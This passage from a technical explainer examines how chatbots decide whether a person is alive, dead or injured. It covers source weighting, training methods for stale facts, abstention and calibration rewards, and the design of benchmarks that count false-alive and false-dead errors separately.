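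Counting repeats of one story as independent reports can make a death seem almost certain. Suppose, using invented figures, that one man in ten of Penhale's age dies within five days of such a fall, and that the celebrity site is 20 times as likely to publish its story if he has died. The story raises the odds of death from 1:9 to 20:9, a chance of about 69%. If the model counts D as a second, independent report, the odds become 400:9, or about 98%. If it gives A the same weight, they become 8,000:9, or 99.9%. That would pass even the strict threshold of about 99% for calling someone dead, although the evidence is still one story without a source. The user's "I heard" shouldn't count as further evidence either, since the user may have read C.

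At 69%, the model can't say flatly that he is dead or alive, so it should report what it found: "I can't confirm that. His daughter said he was in the hospital after a fall on December 5. A celebrity news site reported on December 9 that he had died, but it named no source, and I found no statement from his family." If his daughter announces his death the next day, the model can say that he has died, even if the theater magazine's page still describes him as rehearsing.

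## Training models to be less sure of stale facts

Even if a chatbot weighs its sources well, its model's parameters may still encode a dead person as alive. Developers can change the parameters by training the model on newer text or text with dates, or by training it to be less confident in old facts. Most research on these methods has used facts about jobs, teams and offices, which can change many times, so the results may not hold for deaths.

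### Putting dates in the training text

Most training text reaches a model without a reliable date, so the model learns a blend of answers from the whole period. If x is an unfinished sentence, y the next word and t the year of writing, it learns

P(y | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(y | x, t)

Suppose a model's training data contain 100 sentences about an actor. The 90 written before his death use "is", and the 10 written after it use "was". The model will give "is" a probability of 90%, though the right figure is close to 100% for the years before he died and zero for the years after. It will still give "is" 90% in 2030, because nothing in the mixed data lowers the probability as time passes.

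In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a model on P(y | x, t) instead, by putting a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each passage. They started from T5, a Google language model, and trained it further on news from 2010 to 2018, with names and dates blanked out for the model to fill in. For comparison, they trained one version on the same articles without labels, and nine models on one year each. Their test, TempLAMA, has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries whose answers depend on the year, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for __". The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

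| Version | Answers for 2010–18 | Answers for 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No year labels | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year labels | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The labels raised the scores only a little, but individual answers show how they help. When asked who led the British government in 2011, the unlabeled version named Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the labeled version correctly named David Cameron. No version could give the new answer when a fact had changed after training ended. The labeled version did better on questions about 2019 and 2020 because it kept more of the answers that were still right.

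The researchers also tested confidence with 86 manually written queries about later years. A good model should be surer that the Space Needle will be in Seattle in 2022 than about the host city of that year's NBA All-Star Game, and this difference should grow with each later year. T5 without the news training was about equally certain about every year, although it was often wrong. Both versions trained on all the news were less certain about later years, especially for facts that change often, and the labeled version did this better for the first few years. Part of the improvement therefore came from training evenly on many years, not from the labels.

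On TempLAMA, the version trained with yearly labels lost confidence fastest in facts that had changed before. This pattern could mislead it about deaths. A living person's status has never changed, so a model that learned only this pattern would remain sure that a 90-year-old man was alive. It would also have to learn from many dated deaths that the risk of dying rises with age. Yearly labels are also too coarse to track injuries.

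### Tuning a model to a chosen year

A model can have learned a newer fact and still answer with the older one. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured this with 20,148 questions made from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different answers since 2000. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had training data up to September 2022, but its answers fit the facts of 2019 best.

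The researchers tried three ways of getting the model to answer as of 2022. The first was a prompt with a few examples and the words "as of year 2022, the answer is". The second was further training on 5,000 questions and their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. In the third, which they call adaptive, they trained the model to state a year and then give its answer from that year, using the newest answer it seemed to know.

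| Llama 2 70B | F1 on answers for 2022 | F1 on the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt with the year | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Trained on answers for 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive training | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Training raised the score for 2022 by 62%, but the prompt did almost as well and takes far less compute. With training, however, users don't have to mention the year. For claims about a person's status, the adaptive version is the most promising because it produces dated statements. It was also the only one of the three versions that gave answers correct for at least one year more often than before training.

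Zhao and colleagues picked training questions for which the model's own samples already came close to the right answer, because training on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to make things up. The method therefore brings out knowledge the model already has but adds none. It might correct a false-alive error if the person died a year before the training data ended, but not if they died a year after. Recent years are difficult even before the cutoff. The model did best when tuned to 2019, probably because its data contained too little text about later years. The questions can't include deaths, because a person's status changes only once and every question needed five answers.

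### Training in order of time

Two designs separate training text by period. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a model made of several "experts", each trained on text from one period. For a question about a particular date, the model switches off every expert from a later period. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) presents 26 yearly versions, from 1999 to 2024, each trained further on newer text. Asked about 2015, either design should correctly treat someone who died in 2020 as alive. For questions about today, both still depend on how recent their newest text is.

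In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested whether the order of the training text affects how easily a model learns new facts. They invented 25,000 people with six attributes each, such as employer and birth city, and wrote 1,000 records about each person, spread over 2000 to 2024. They trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records shuffled. The first group became "specialists", which answered well about the most recent records but quickly forgot earlier ones. The second became "generalists", which could answer about any year.

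The specialists needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a changed or new fact. Zhao and Zhu estimate the number of steps as

N ≈ D / (η × A × ‖g‖₁)

D is the gap between the log-probabilities of the old and the new answer, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), A is a constant, and ‖g‖₁ is the size of the initial gradient from the new fact. In one comparison of the smallest models, the specialist's gap was 3% larger than the generalist's, but its gradient was twice as large. The specialist needed 53 steps and the generalist 73.

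A specialist is appealing for status claims because the last records about a dead person use "was". But it hardly uses the year in its predictions, so it does badly on questions about the past. Zhao and Zhu got most of the benefit on both current and past questions by shuffling the older records and ordering only the recent ones. When they trained the model Gemma 2 9B a little further in this way, its accuracy on questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%.

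A developer who tried this on web text would need to know when each page was written. The crawl date isn't enough, because new releases of Common Crawl contain old copies of biographies. Recent data can affect a model's grammar as well as its facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the present year implied by OLMo 2 1B's verb tenses moved from 2021 to 2023 between the first and second stages of its pre-training.

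### Refreshing the parameters

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers can instead continue training an old one on new text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated eleven years of this with 114 releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. The models were trained first on the earliest release, then on the others one at a time.

Models trained only on new text forgot much of the old. Replay counters this by mixing earlier text into each round of training. If α is the share of new text in round t, each earlier release contributes (1 − α)/(t − 1). With α at one half, the new release makes up 50% of the text in round 101, and each of the 100 older ones makes up 0.5%. Combined with a learning rate that shrank from round to round, this mix nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less compute.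 Giving every release an equal share worked worse, because by round 101 the new one made up only 1% of the text.

Replay has a drawback for claims about a person's status, because the old pages describe people who have since died as living. Li and colleagues found that replay helped with stable subjects such as mathematics but could do harm with fast-changing ones such as the PyTorch programming library. A person's death is more like a new version of PyTorch, because it makes the old pages wrong. Year labels could reduce the conflict, since a page labeled 2015 supports claims only about 2015. When Dhingra and colleagues refreshed their labeled model with equal parts old and new text, it matched 300,000 steps of retraining in 10,000 steps and kept its older facts, while the unlabeled version lost some of them.

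Removing duplicates can also undo the benefit of new text, because a program might discard an updated page in which only a few key facts have changed, such as an encyclopedia article whose subject has just died. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each month but not across months.

### Why editing in one death is not enough

Fact editing changes a single statement and doesn't need the supply of new text that continued training does. Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit replaces the object, so (Arthur Penhale, status, alive) becomes (Arthur Penhale, status, dead). An editing program then looks for a small change to the model's parameters that makes the new object its most likely answer.

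Other facts have to change as well. If Penhale has died, his wife is a widow, any office he held is vacant, and sentences about his work need the past tense. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named such consequences "ripple effects" and introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for them. Edits to famous subjects tend to have more consequences. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a change of US president, which should also change the First Lady but not the capital or the currency.

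A model doesn't derive these consequences from the edited fact. It learned "the current pope is Francis" and the facts of Francis's life from different sentences, so an edit saying that he has died can leave him as the current pope. According to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), an edit is most likely to spread to a related fact if learning either one would push the model's parameters in a similar direction. Logically connected facts don't always meet this condition. Edits can also spread too far. After an edit whose object was "Syria", one model answered "Syria" even when asked for something else, such as a language. A similar error after an edit about someone's death could make the model say that the person's living wife or brother is dead.

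*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits on well-known subjects, using three editing methods. The table gives the share of correct answers. Its middle column shows what each measure would mean for a death, using example questions that don't come from the benchmark. The examples follow the definitions in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) for the measures it defines.

| What the measure tests | Example for a death | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
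|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | "Is Artie Penhale alive?" | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| A fact that follows logically | "Is Penhale's wife a widow?" | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| A further fact about the new object | "In which country did he die?" (after an edit adding the city) | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| The subject described indirectly | "Is the founder of the Penzance Players alive?" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
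| Unrelated facts that should stay | "Where was Penhale born?" | 60% | 50% | 22% |

The two better methods always carried the edit over to another name, but no method ever carried it over to an indirect description. The three scores of exactly zero may partly reflect how the benchmark words or grades these questions. Still, *RIPPLECOT* (2024) summarizes earlier tests with a similar pattern, in which edited models did worst on two-step questions and got worse as the number of steps grew. Editing also damaged unrelated facts, and even the best method left only 60% of them intact (last row).

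RippleEdits doesn't test verb tense. Editing also scales poorly, since a developer would have to edit the model for each death and its consequences. A list of recent deaths is simpler to maintain and doesn't change the model's other facts. Zhao and Zhu found that training on data in chronological order reduced the resources existing editing methods need by up to 46% and forgetting by up to 63%, but they didn't test whether the model also updated the consequences of each edit.

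### Training a model to abstain

Updating a model with new facts can't cover deaths that happen after the last update, so developers also need to train it to express doubt when its answer may be wrong. A common approach is to ask the model each training question several times, then fine-tune it to give the correct answer to questions it usually gets right and to say "I don't know" to those it usually gets wrong.

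For status claims, this approach has the same flaw as penalties for needless searches, because it judges the model by what happened to each person. Among men who were 80 at the cutoff, it would reward "alive" for those still living and "I don't know" for those who have died since, a difference the model could learn only by memorizing names. The model should instead give the same kind of answer about everyone with the same risk, such as "he was alive in June 2026".

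Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small models to abstain on unanswerable questions about periods in the past. One question asks who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. The French actress had none then, but GPT-4o gave a name. Each question came with a document to read. The researchers first had a model with 1.5 billion parameters imitate worked solutions, then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and a program scores them. An exact answer earned 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and an answer to an unanswerable question or a needless abstention earned none.

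This scoring encourages guessing. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a question has no answer, and the model is certain to answer correctly if it has one. Answering then scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on average, while abstaining scores 0.6. Abstaining scores higher only when the chance of no answer exceeds two thirds.

The trained model gave an exact answer to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, 3.5 and 5.8 percentage points more than GPT-4o. It learned to abstain more often when it should on the easier questions, but mostly stopped abstaining on the harder ones. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model rarely abstained, and when 50% were, it abstained on everything.

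What the model learned didn't carry over to other subjects either. Before training, it abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, but also on 1,047 questions that had answers. After training on the easier questions, it abstained on only 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that learns to abstain on questions about jobs or marriages will also do so on questions about deaths.

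Systems can also refuse answerable questions without any training to be less sure. The contest entry by Khalil and Mourad used only prompts and repeated sampling. It gave no answer in 89% of the cases where none existed, but an answer did exist in 28% of the cases where it gave none.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can also score the probability that a model states, which avoids a forced choice between answering and abstaining. One such reward uses the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of weather forecasts:

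reward = 1 − (c − y)²

Here c is the stated probability that the person is alive, and y is 1 if the person is alive and 0 if not. The man in the earlier example was 80 at the cutoff 18 months ago and has a 91.5% chance of being alive. If the model gives 99%, its reward is 0.9999 if he is alive and 0.0199 if he is dead, an average of 0.917. If it gives 91.5%, the average is 0.922, the highest possible, so the model gets the most reward on average by giving the true probability.

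The difference between 0.917 and 0.922 is small, however, so the reward does little to discourage overconfidence. For a man of 35, who has a 99.6% chance of being alive, claiming complete certainty lowers the average reward by only about 0.00002. A reward based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome penalizes confident errors more heavily. For the man of 80, its average is −0.40 if the model says 99% and −0.29 if it says 91.5%. If the model were completely certain that someone was alive and that person had died, the reward would be negative infinity.

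The training examples need to include people who died after the model's data ended, along with similar people who are still alive, and the current date given in them has to vary. If every example were set 18 months after the cutoff, the model could learn a single risk of death for 80-year-old men and still state it three years later. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, cite evidence that further training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable, but also several studies in which stated confidence was unreliable or didn't carry over to new kinds of questions.

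### What reasoning training does to abstention

AbstentionBench tests whether models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises and some whose answers have changed since training. Expressing uncertainty or adding a caveat counts as abstaining, as does refusing outright, so "He was alive in June 2026, but I have no information after that" should pass.

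Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models correctly declined to answer 24% less often on average. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on mathematics and science questions, but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining to answer. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. The researchers suspect the models decline less because this kind of training usually rewards a correct final answer.

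On questions whose answers had changed since training, as a person's status can, the more accurate models tended to abstain less. Larger models did no better at abstaining than smaller ones. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many needless refusals. The grading was uncertain, because the language model that judged whether an answer was an abstention was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

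*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on it. It also proposes a way to make them abstain more. This is encouraging for problems with missing information, where the gap is visible in the question, but less so for deaths after the training cutoff.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and the loss of abstention is not inevitable. In OpenAI's comparison on short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini. Both are reasoning models, so the difference must come from something else in how OpenAI built them.

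### Critiquing answers that use later knowledge

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the reverse problem, in which a model uses facts from after the date given in the question. If a user says that today is May 1, 2015, and asks about Twitter, the answer may mention that Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Historians and people who test investment strategies on old data need models that can leave out later facts.

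The method trains a student model to judge answers. Each example contains a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer, which may use facts from after that date. GPT-5.4 writes a critique that points out any such facts, explains why the answer can't use them and gives a verdict. The student learns to produce this critique. After training, it answers questions directly, without writing a critique.

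The researchers measured leakage, the share of questions about an event for which the model revealed an outcome from after the cutoff. Leakage in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, fell from 76.8% to 0.8%, compared with 35.5% after ordinary training on correct answers. GPT-5.4 itself leaked in 22.3% of cases. A model that declined every question would also have zero leakage, so low leakage doesn't show that the answers were useful. In a second task, writing encyclopedia-style text, leakage fell from 21.8% to 14.0% while factual accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2%.

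This training gives a model no new information and doesn't teach it that its facts may be out of date, but the idea that an answer can be valid for one date and not for another also applies to stale facts. A developer could reverse the examples by giving the model the date of its latest evidence, today's date and the answer "Arthur Penhale is alive". The critique would then be that the evidence supports only "alive in June 2026" and that a man of 81 may well have died in the 18 months since. One of Ding and colleagues' experiments suggests that the critique has to be about dates. When they replaced it with a general check for factual errors, leakage in the encyclopedia task returned to about its original level. Checking "Penhale is alive" against the training data would also reveal no error.

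The original method could also cause harm in a chatbot with web search. Many system prompts state a knowledge cutoff, and a model trained to exclude everything after a given date might treat that date as an instruction to ignore new reports of a death. Ding and colleagues didn't test this.

### Which errors each design addresses

The table compares the designs by the errors they could prevent. The entries are inferences from how each method works, except where a study measured the effect.

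| Design | False-alive errors | False-dead errors | Tested on deaths or injuries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year labels in training text | Could separate old biographies from newer obituaries | Could help with questions about years before a death | No, TempLAMA covers jobs, teams, offices and similar facts |
| Tuning to a chosen year | Could bring out deaths the model has learned of | Little effect | No, each question needed at least five answers |
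| Training in order of time | Favors the latest record of a person | Little effect, and harmful for questions about the past | No, the invented people never die |
| Continued training | Adds deaths reported in the new text | Could add later corrections of false reports | Not separately |
| Fact editing | Corrects the edited person, but few of the consequences | Can create them, if the edit spreads or the report was false | No results for deaths |
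| Abstention tuning | Turns some into "I don't know" | Turns some into "I don't know" | No |
| Confidence rewards | Could lower confidence as time passes, even for unknown deaths | Penalizes overconfident reports of death | No |
| Temporal critique | None directly, but the reversed version might help | Prevents the use of a later death in answers set before it | Not separately |

Only confidence rewards, abstention tuning and a reversed temporal critique could help with a death that no training text mentions. The two experiments that dealt directly with deaths, the role-play test by Bai and colleagues and the dead-or-alive check by Khalil and Mourad, changed no model parameters. None of these designs has results for injuries, and the designs that add facts are too slow to help with them.

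## Testing a system on the living, the dead and the injured

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 people, 30 of whom have died since the model's training data ended. If the chatbot always answers "alive", it scores 97% and misses every death. Another chatbot searches the web and finds 27 of the deaths. It never calls a living person dead, but it answers "can't tell" for 50 of the living. Only three of its answers are false, yet its accuracy is lower, at 94.7%, because the "can't tell" answers don't count as correct.

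Accuracy is misleading here because the living far outnumber the dead, and because it treats an admission of doubt as an error. A useful test reports four results instead:

- **False-alive rate:** the share of dead people whom the chatbot presents as alive.
- **False-dead rate:** the share of living people whom it presents as dead.
- **Abstention rate:** the share of people whose present condition it leaves open, with separate figures for the dead and the living.
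- **Calibration:** measured separately by age and by fame.

Injuries need two separate error rates, one for answers that make a person's condition sound better than it is and one for answers that make it sound worse. A dated statement such as "he was alive in June 2026, and I have no information after that" counts as an abstention if the date is right. If he died in May 2026, the statement is a false-alive error.

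Testers should measure calibration separately for each group because errors in different groups can cancel out. For example, a test might include 500 men who were 35 at the cutoff and 500 who were 80. Eighteen months later, about 99.6% of the younger men and 91.5% of the older men are alive. A chatbot that gives every man a 95.5% chance of being alive will look perfectly calibrated overall, though its estimate is about four points too low for the younger men and four points too high for the older men.

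The effect of a false-dead rate also depends on what share of the people in the test are dead. Suppose a chatbot detects 90% of deaths and has a false-dead rate of 1%. With 500 dead and 500 living people, it would report 450 real deaths and 5 false ones. With the 30 dead and 970 living people in the first example, it would report 27 real deaths and about 10 false ones, so more than a quarter of its death reports would be wrong. A test can include as many dead people as are needed to measure the rates, but the developer then has to use those rates to work out how many death reports would be wrong among the people users ask about.

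### Benchmarks built on changing facts

RealTime QA and FreshQA were the forerunners of today's tests. RealTime QA, which began in 2022, releases new questions every week from news quizzes such as CNN's. FreshQA has a fixed list of 600 questions that annotators wrote to resemble search queries. It groups them by how quickly their answers change and includes some with false premises. Its maintainers recheck the answers every week but, as Phukan and colleagues point out, answers can go out of date between checks. If the answer key says that someone is alive and the person dies the next day, a chatbot that correctly reports the death will be marked wrong.

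A chatbot can also do well on FreshQA without looking anything up. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from recent news to reduce this problem. A program takes events from Wikipedia's archive of current events, finds about five articles on each, and has GPT-5.1 write a question and answer that require more than one of them. GPT-5.1 then answers the question again from the articles, and the program drops the question if the two answers differ. One of the researchers checked the remaining questions by hand, rejecting about 15%, to get a set of 200 about events in November and December 2025.

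Without search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of FreshQA correctly but only 20.5% of these new questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 70.8% to 13.0%. FreshQA scores therefore partly measure memory. The gap somewhat exaggerates the role of memory, because many of FreshQA's answers change slowly and the new questions are harder by design. On FreshQA's 154 fast-changing questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 46.8% right without search.

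Models also got some of the new questions right by guessing. GPT-5.2, for example, correctly inferred from the CIA's history of covert operations that the agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock. On a test of who is alive, a guess of "alive" is even more likely to be right. A developer therefore has to run the test without search as well, to find out how many right answers depended on search.

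Results also depended on the search tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' tool and 40% with Anthropic's, while GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the researchers' tool and 90% with OpenAI's. The researchers couldn't control how much the companies' tools searched, so the comparison isn't strict, but the differences are large enough that developers have to test the product users get.

LiveNewsBench can't test knowledge of injuries, because Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to avoid questions whose answers may change. "Is she still in the hospital?" is one such question. The researchers are working on an extension that includes questions of this kind.

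### Six chatbots and the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the study Stanford HAI summarized, tested chatbots on same-day BBC stories using the companies' own search tools from the start. The researchers collected the top 15 articles each day from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions a day for each service. Over 14 days, this produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. On four days, the researchers also altered one detail in questions from the English service to test how four of the chatbots handled a false premise.

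| Chatbot | All questions | Hindi questions | Right despite a false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | – | – |

The scores in the first column are a large advance on the best RealTime QA results, which were about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, though the questions differ too much for a strict comparison. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions it was tested on, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 means little. Without search, the chatbots scored 31 to 46 percentage points lower on the English questions.

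When the researchers gave the chatbots one day's questions in both formats, accuracy fell from 86.9% with multiple-choice options to about 71% without them. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same. The graders, three language models, marked replies such as "I could not find" as wrong, so part of the drop may reflect caution rather than false statements. A test on deaths has to count such replies separately from false statements. It should also use free-form answers, because the option "dead" would suggest something that the user may not have mentioned.

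Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, with an average of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English-language sources with different details, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 gave a figure of 10% from another source. Some of the gap comes from the subjects that BBC Hindi covers, and the researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favored English results. Still, a chatbot could easily miss the death of someone covered only by Hindi newspapers, so testing only in English would probably understate the false-alive rate for Hindi speakers.

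The chatbots did far worse on questions with false premises, even though these had a sixth option for rejecting the question. Detecting the error and answering correctly were partly separate abilities. Grok 4 missed 41% of the false premises but still chose the right answer to most questions, because its searches often found the facts. Claude detected 78% but often failed to choose the right option. If the false premise is that someone has died, detecting it matters more than choosing the right option, because a user who learns that the person is alive no longer needs the date of death.

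One of the altered questions begins with a false statement, "Jesse Jackson Jr. has passed away at the age of 84," and asks for his birth name. It was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 gave a birth name for the son and didn't mention that he was alive. Another question reverses who lived and who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. It asks about the makeup of the group of six survivors, and one option describes the nine victims instead.

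In the examples from the main test, any death is already mentioned in the question. Grok 4, for instance, was told that the actor James Van Der Beek had died and was asked at what stage doctors found his cancer. It answered correctly, but that doesn't show whether it would have known of his death without being told. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can be trusted on who is alive.

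### Asking before the fact check exists

When a death hoax starts to spread, no fact check exists yet, and a chatbot has only the raw reports. Since February 2026, Full Fact has tested chatbots on other false claims at the same stage. Its reporters ask Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question just before publishing a fact check, then ask it again afterwards. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Most involved images and videos. For instance, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real.

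Asking a chatbot the same question before and after a fact check is published shows whether it can work out the truth by itself or needs someone else's correction. After publication, several chatbots corrected themselves, often by citing the fact check. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York. That had been true until the end of 2025, so the error may well have come from old training data.

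Full Fact published a list of errors rather than an error rate, so its results don't show how often chatbots go wrong. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API rather than ordinary ChatGPT. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. The objection about old models is fair, but the retest took place after Full Fact had contacted Google. Many of the fact checks were probably online by then, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered before they appeared.

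### Tests that come close

As of December 2026, no published test seems to measure both how often a system calls dead people alive and how often it calls living people dead, and none seems to cover injuries. The closest is the set of direct and indirect requests by Phukan and colleagues. Everyone in it has died, so it can't measure how often a system calls living people dead, and a chatbot that called everybody dead would get a perfect score on the direct questions. The benchmark also marks uncertain answers wrong, so "I can't confirm whether he is alive" scores the same as "he is alive".

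They also found that reasoning effort can greatly change how models compare. They gave five models the same search tool and 200 indirect requests. At low effort, Kimi K2.6 got 78.5% right and GPT-5.4 got 26.0%. At high effort, Kimi got 79.0% and GPT-5.4 got 90.5%. A comparison of chatbots has to state the effort setting, and ideally use the default one.

An early informal test, described in *Exploring ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff* (Mazur, 2023), also used only people who had died. To find where the model's knowledge ended, Mazur planned to ask ChatGPT repeatedly for the death dates of 168 celebrities who died between January 2022 and August 2023. Celebrity deaths suited this because newspapers report them widely and the dates are easy to check.

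The contest Khalil and Mourad entered, in which systems name the city where a person died, includes living people and penalizes systems that treat them as dead. The organizers' baseline system always names a city, so it scores zero on every living person. The contest can't measure how often systems treat dead people as alive, because a system that names no city for a dead person may just not know where they died. The role-play experiment by Bai and colleagues included six living celebrities, such as Taylor Swift, as a check, but its main subjects had been dead for decades.

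### Whom to include

A test of status claims needs several groups of people, because each group exposes different errors.

| Group | Errors it can reveal | Where to find the people |
|---|---|---|
| People who died after the measured cutoff | False-alive | Dated lists of deaths, in several bands of fame |
| Living people of similar age, occupation and fame | False-dead and needless doubt | The same encyclopedia or database |
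| Living targets of death hoaxes | False-dead | Fact-checkers' archives and current rumors |
| People whose injury or illness has changed | Both | Statements from families, hospitals and police |
| Living people who share a name with someone who has just died | False-dead | Recent obituaries |

The hoax group needs to be matched with people who really died after hoaxes about them. Otherwise, a chatbot that dismisses every rumor would get full marks. The group with changed conditions should include people who recovered as well as people who died, and can also include missing people and people in custody.

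Each person in the test needs a record of what happened, when it happened and when someone in a position to know confirmed it. For the living, the record should include a recent dated appearance or statement. These records need checking throughout the test, because about five in every 1,000 men aged 80 die each month. A chatbot that correctly reports one of these deaths shouldn't lose points for it, so graders should judge each answer by the facts at the time the chatbot gave it, as in the EBU and BBC study.

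### What to ask and when

The developer should ask each question about both the living and the dead.

| Request | Good answer if X is alive | Good answer if X has died |
|---|---|---|
| "Is X alive?" | "Yes" | "No", with the date of death |
| "Write an invitation for X to speak next month." | The invitation | A note that X has died |
| "When did X die?" | A correction | The date of death |

A chatbot that accepts every premise will fail the last question when the person is alive, and one that rejects every premise will fail it when the person is dead. The altered BBC questions test only for the first fault. The test also needs requests that don't name anyone, like Phukan and colleagues' requests for recommendations. For an injured person, "Is X still in the hospital?" is a question about their condition, while "How is X's recovery going?" presupposes that they survived.

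Testers should run every question once with search and once without. The run without search also shows the effect of the system prompt. Suzgun and colleagues quote a published prompt in which xAI tells Grok that its knowledge is "continuously updated" and has "no strict knowledge cutoff", although the training data of the version they tested ended in November 2024. An instruction like this could plausibly lead a chatbot to state more claims without hedging when it can't search.

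Search results change quickly after a death, so a developer could ask the system about the person one hour, six hours, one day, three days, one week and one month after the first report, in several new chats each time. In the first hour, the right answer may be that a death has been reported but not confirmed, but that answer would be too cautious a week later. For an injured person, the right answer may be different at every stage.

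Repeated questions also let the developer measure delay. This could be the time from confirmation of a real death until the chatbot reports it in at least nine chats out of ten, or, for a hoax, the time until the chatbot stops repeating the false report. Neither can be measured later, because a search made next month will return obituaries that didn't exist in the first hour. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how to select people, such as by including every death that a particular news agency reports in March, and then run the test as the news comes in.

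Such a test produces thousands of answers, so a language model will probably have to do most of the grading. This can work well for direct questions. In the study by Phukan and colleagues, the model's grades matched those of a person who had not seen them on 198 of 200 direct answers about deaths. Answers about injuries are more nuanced, so people should check a larger sample of those.

### How the choice of penalty changes the winner

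To compare two chatbots by a single score, a developer has to decide how bad each error is. The following table shows invented results for 200 dead and 200 living people. Both scoring rules give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. The first deducts 9 points for either error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.9. The second deducts 9 for a false-alive error and 45 for a false-dead error.

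| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Always "alive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead people called dead | 150 | 185 | 0 |
| Dead people called alive | 30 | 5 | 200 |
| Dead people, no answer | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Living people called alive | 185 | 180 | 200 |
| Living people called dead | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Living people, no answer | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 91% | 50% |
| Score with equal penalties | 56 | 230 | −1,600 |
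| Score with a higher penalty for false-dead errors | 20 | −130 | −1,600 |

Chatbot B is more accurate and wins easily when both errors carry the same penalty. When the penalty for a false-dead error is five times that for a false-alive error, chatbot A wins, and B scores below zero, which is what a chatbot that never answers would score. The two tie when the false-dead penalty is about 28 points, a little over three times the false-alive penalty. A published ranking therefore has to include its penalties, and should include the counts so that readers can apply their own penalties.

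Which chatbot scores higher also depends on how many of the people are dead. In the table, half are dead. If only 3% were dead, as in the first example, and the chatbots' error rates stayed the same, then with equal penalties A would average 0.84 points per question and B 0.46. Always answering "alive" would average 0.70 and beat B, because B says that one in twenty living people is dead. With equal penalties, B beats A only if more than about a quarter of the questions are about people who have died. That share could be realistic for questions such as "Did X die?" but is unlikely for birthday messages, so a developer should estimate it from real conversations for each kind of request.

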